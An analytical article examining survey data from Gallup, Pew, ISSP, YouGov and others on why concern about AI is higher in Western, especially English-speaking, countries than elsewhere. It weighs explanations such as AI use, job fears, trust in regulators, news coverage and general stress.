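Three countries prove very little, but they do make it harder to blame Western worry on heavy use.

Part of the contrast between the West and poorer countries may come from who answers. Where nearly everyone has heard of AI, the results include people with no interest in it, but in a country like Malawi most of those people haven't heard of AI and are left out. This can't be the main explanation, though, because nearly all Singaporeans have heard of AI and Singapore is among the most positive countries.

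### What causes what

Gallup doesn't claim that using AI reduces worry. Diego-Rosell called causality "the biggest unanswered question" in an interview with Gault, and Gallup wrote that its survey can't establish whether trust leads to use, use builds trust, or both.

Using AI plausibly reduces worry, since someone who drafts emails with a chatbot every morning gets used to it and learns what it does badly. But people who already like or trust AI are more likely to take it up. According to Carrier Management, about half of American employees use AI once a year or not at all. Among those who have AI tools at work and don't use them, 46% say they prefer to keep working the way they do now. This shows that people's inclinations affect whether they use AI, although preferring the old way isn't the same as being afraid of AI.

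A third factor could also cause both frequent use and low worry. In its 2025 survey, Pew Research Center found more concern among women, older people, people with less education and those who used the internet less. Education is a likely factor in Canada. An Angus Reid Institute poll, reported in July 2026 by the Canadian Chinese-language site 华侨网, found that university graduates and people with high incomes use AI more actively. Age is a less convincing explanation in the United States, where most people under 30 use chatbots but 55% of them told Pew this year that they were more concerned than excited.

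A general liking for new technology may matter more. In an earlier Gallup survey of Americans, support for AI differed by roughly 20 points between people who used smart devices, such as robotic vacuums and fitness trackers, and people who didn't. People learn almost nothing about ChatGPT from using a robotic vacuum, so it's more likely that people who enjoy gadgets also tend to like AI.

In most of its surveys from 2023 to 2026, Gallup found that workers who used AI at least a few times a week were more than twice as likely as others to be acutely concerned about losing their jobs to it. But the gap never exceeded 6.7 percentage points, because fairly few workers in either group were that concerned. Gallup suggests that people who see AI speed up their own tasks start to wonder whether they are still needed. The type of job could also explain the difference, since an accountant has more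 use for a chatbot than a roofer does and also more reason to fear it.

Employers' decisions to adopt AI also seem to affect how much workers worry. SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work* reports that 18% of American employees think AI or automation is likely to eliminate their job within five years, compared with 23% of those whose employer has adopted AI.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could take a group of people who rarely use AI, pick half of them at random to use it every day for several months, and compare how worried the two halves were afterward. The next best option would be a panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly and could show whether they became less worried after they started using AI or were less worried to begin with. The World Poll can't show this because it draws a new sample each year.

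### Rising use and steady concern

Concern about AI hasn't fallen in the United States as use has spread, although a fall might be expected if using AI calms people. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports large increases over the past year in how much Americans use AI and how much they say they know about it, while Pew's measure of concern barely moved. Gallup also found that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose by seven points in a year, to 27%.

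In Canada, the share of people who use AI several times a day rose from 10% in November 2025 to 16% in July 2026, but concern persisted. Angus Reid also found that 56% of Canadians thought AI was more likely to increase inequality, while 7% thought it was more likely to increase equality. Most said they knew at least something about AI, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain their doubts.

These trends are weaker evidence than they look, because even a real calming effect would be hard to see in national figures. Suppose daily use in the United States had risen from zero to its present 23%, and each new daily user had moved from the less frequent group, where 80% are worried, to the daily group, where 68% are. National worry would have fallen by 0.23 × 12, or about 3 points, which a few months of bad news could easily hide.

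The same caution applies to the opposite claim. Google's 2024 survey found that use had risen by ten points to 48% worldwide and that excitement had risen too. Walker presented this as attitudes improving "as AI use becomes more widespread", but use and excitement could have risen in the same year without being connected.

### How much the country matters

A large academic survey suggests that people's views on AI depend much more on the person than on the country. In October, *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyzed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. The answers came from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a network of research institutions that ask the same questions in many countries. The paper looked at worry that AI and other machines will take over many jobs within ten years, and at discomfort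 with riding in a driverless car or being operated on by a robot. Only about 5 to 7% of the variation in these attitudes was between countries, and the rest was among people within the same country.

That sounds as if countries hardly differ, but they do. For yes/no outcomes like these, the usual calculation is:

share between countries = σ² ÷ (σ² + π²/3)

Here σ² is the variance between countries in the log-odds of being worried, for example, and π²/3 (about 3.29) is the fixed variance the method assigns to differences among individuals. A share of 5% gives a σ of about 0.42. On average, 60% of people in the 29 countries worried about jobs. A country one standard deviation below that average would have about 50% worried, and one standard deviation above would have about 69%. The actual figures range from 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines. National averages can therefore be far apart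 even when knowing a person's country does little to predict that person's views.

Differences between countries would probably account for a larger share of the variation in Gallup's poll, because most of the ISSP's 29 countries are in Europe or rich, and none is like Malawi or Nigeria. The ISSP's questions are also narrower than Gallup's question about feelings. Its fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so some people may have answered before they had heard of ChatGPT.

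### Fear for jobs

Fear of job losses may explain why people in rich countries worry more, since more of them do the office work that chatbots are good at. In its report on the 15-country Public First survey, GZERO Media links pessimism in advanced economies to fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs. Pew also found that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect job cuts.

The ISSP results don't fit this pattern well. Finland is rich and has the least worry about jobs, while the Philippines is much poorer and has the most. The Philippines is also one of the few countries where Pew found more people unsure about AI's effect on jobs than expecting losses, so people can evidently worry a lot about something they aren't sure will happen. The United States, at 68%, is eight points above the ISSP average, a much smaller lead than it has in general worry about AI in Gallup's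 poll.

Most Western workers don't seem to fear for their own jobs, either. In August 2025, YouGov surveyed nine Western countries (separately from its 17-market survey). Depending on the country, 45% to 66% of people expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but only 16% to 27% of workers were worried about their current job. If job losses explain the West's worry, people are mostly worried about other people's jobs, or about the future.

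Some people may be thinking of other harms. *What's scaring people about AI?* by Travis M. reports that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest of the 16 concerns in a study of Americans. Only 2.4% of participants worried more about AI's effects on themselves than on society.

Ipsos' *Why do we worry so much about AI?* offers a related explanation, which it calls a pet theory. It suggests that Americans see harms such as lost privacy as close and personal, and benefits such as new medical treatments as distant. Ipsos tested the idea and found some support for it, though Americans also counted better online search among the near-term effects. Ipsos tested it only on Americans, so the results don't show whether people elsewhere see the benefits as closer. That is plausible for China, where 93% in Gallup's poll expect AI to improve their daily life.

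### The English-speaking countries

The "Worried West" might be better described as English-speaking countries plus the Netherlands. Most people speak English in five of the seven countries, and English is an official language in Malta. Gallup's poll doesn't yet show which description fits better, because it lacks data from Germany and France.

YouGov can, because its nine countries include four English-speaking ones (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) and five in continental Western Europe (Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). People in the English-speaking countries were consistently more negative:

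| | English-speaking countries | Continental countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 25–28% | up to 49% (Spain) |
| AI will do more harm than good | 31–36% | 14–27% |
| Worried about AI's effect on their future career | 33–36% | 21–28% |
| Same, ages 18 to 29 | 40–49% | 23–38% |

Differences in use are unlikely to explain this, because daily personal use was between 11% and 19% in all nine countries. The countries differed most on what AI had already done to job security. In Britain, negative answers led positive ones by 56 points, while in Spain positive answers led by 10.

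Social Europe described a poll of nearly 14,000 people that found a similar divide. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% across seven countries in continental Europe. Up to 57% of people on the left in the United States and Britain considered AI harmful, while similar groups in Hungary, Poland and Spain gave mostly positive or neutral answers.

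This explanation has two problems. Pew's 2025 survey found as much concern in Italy as in the United States, and nearly as much in Greece, so continental Europe isn't consistently less worried. In Gallup's poll, worry is also higher in the Netherlands than in four of the five mainly English-speaking countries.

The English language itself is an unlikely cause, because Singapore, Nigeria and Kenya all use English widely and are far more positive. Perhaps the rich English-speaking countries share something else, such as similar media, job markets or politics, but these surveys don't show which matters.

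### Trust in government

People might worry less about AI if they expect their government to control it. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that people who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. In Greece, one of the most concerned countries, only 22% trusted their country to do this. Americans were split, with 44% trusting their country and 47% distrusting it. *Attitude Toward AI Use*, from the Singaporean accountants' institute ISCA, reports that Southeast Asian countries have the highest trust in their governments to regulate AI responsibly and are more optimistic than the United States and Europe about its effects on work and the economy.

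A rough comparison of American political parties suggests that distrust of regulation isn't the main reason for concern about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI, a difference of 18 points. But in 2026, the share of people who were more concerned than excited differed by only 7 points between the parties. If distrust were the main reason for concern, that gap should be larger. About half of Republicans were more concerned than excited, even though a majority of Republicans had trusted the government a year earlier.

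Liking AI could also lead people to trust the regulator, since they may see little that needs regulating.

### News of AI dangers

Gault suggests that Americans are worried because AI company insiders keep telling them that the technology could end all life on Earth. The widely covered warnings of September 2026 can't explain Gallup's results, because Gallup finished its interviews in July. Earlier news could have contributed, and Begeek lists layoffs, disappearing entry-level jobs, cases of psychosis linked to AI, and predictions of mass job losses from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic.

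Concern in the United States jumped between 2022 and 2023 and has changed little since, so news from any single year after 2023 is unlikely to be the main cause. People can worry about AI without expecting it to kill everyone, and fear of extinction from AI wasn't prominent in 2025 either. When YouGov asked people in nine countries to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 9% to 16% included AI or robots, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war.

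News coverage could explain why the West worries most only if it were also more alarming there or affected people more. Researchers could start to test this by comparing coverage in, say, the Netherlands and Singapore from the period when Gallup did its interviews.

### Egypt and Palestine

Diego-Rosell suggests that general stress lies behind the negative results in Egypt and Palestine. This is at least possible, because everyday distress is common. Worldwide, 39% of adults reported worry and 37% reported stress in the 2024 World Poll, according to Lightnews (2025), which republishes Gallup's posts.

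Only a very strong effect could account for these two exceptions, however. Suppose everyday worry makes people 20 points more likely to feel negative about AI and 20 points less likely to feel positive. If 60% of people in a country were worried in everyday life instead of 39%, the negative share would rise by about 4 points and the positive share would fall by about 4, shrinking the positive lead by about 8 points. That could change which feeling leads in a country where the two were already nearly even, but it wouldn't come close to reversing a 31-point lead, the gap between Gallup's two medians.

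If general distress explains worry about AI, it is also unclear why Israel, which has lived through war too, leans positive. Gault applies the same explanation to the United States, where people may also have been anxious already. Americans are unusually anxious about their political system. In an international Gallup poll reported by Newsday, about a third named politics and government as their country's top problem, roughly the same share as in Spain and South Korea. Yet Spaniards were the warmest toward AI in the nine countries YouGov polled, and South Korea is one of the few countries where Pew found more excitement than concern.

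Palestinians may have a more direct reason to dislike AI. Gault notes that Israel has used it to choose bombing targets in Gaza. Their dislike would then be a reaction to how AI has been used rather than part of a general mood. This explanation applies less clearly to Egypt.

The World Poll's questions about everyday emotions could be used to test whether general distress explains Egyptians' negative feelings about AI. It would be a good explanation if Egyptians who had felt little worry the day before leaned positive about AI, and a poor one if they were just as negative as those who had felt a lot.
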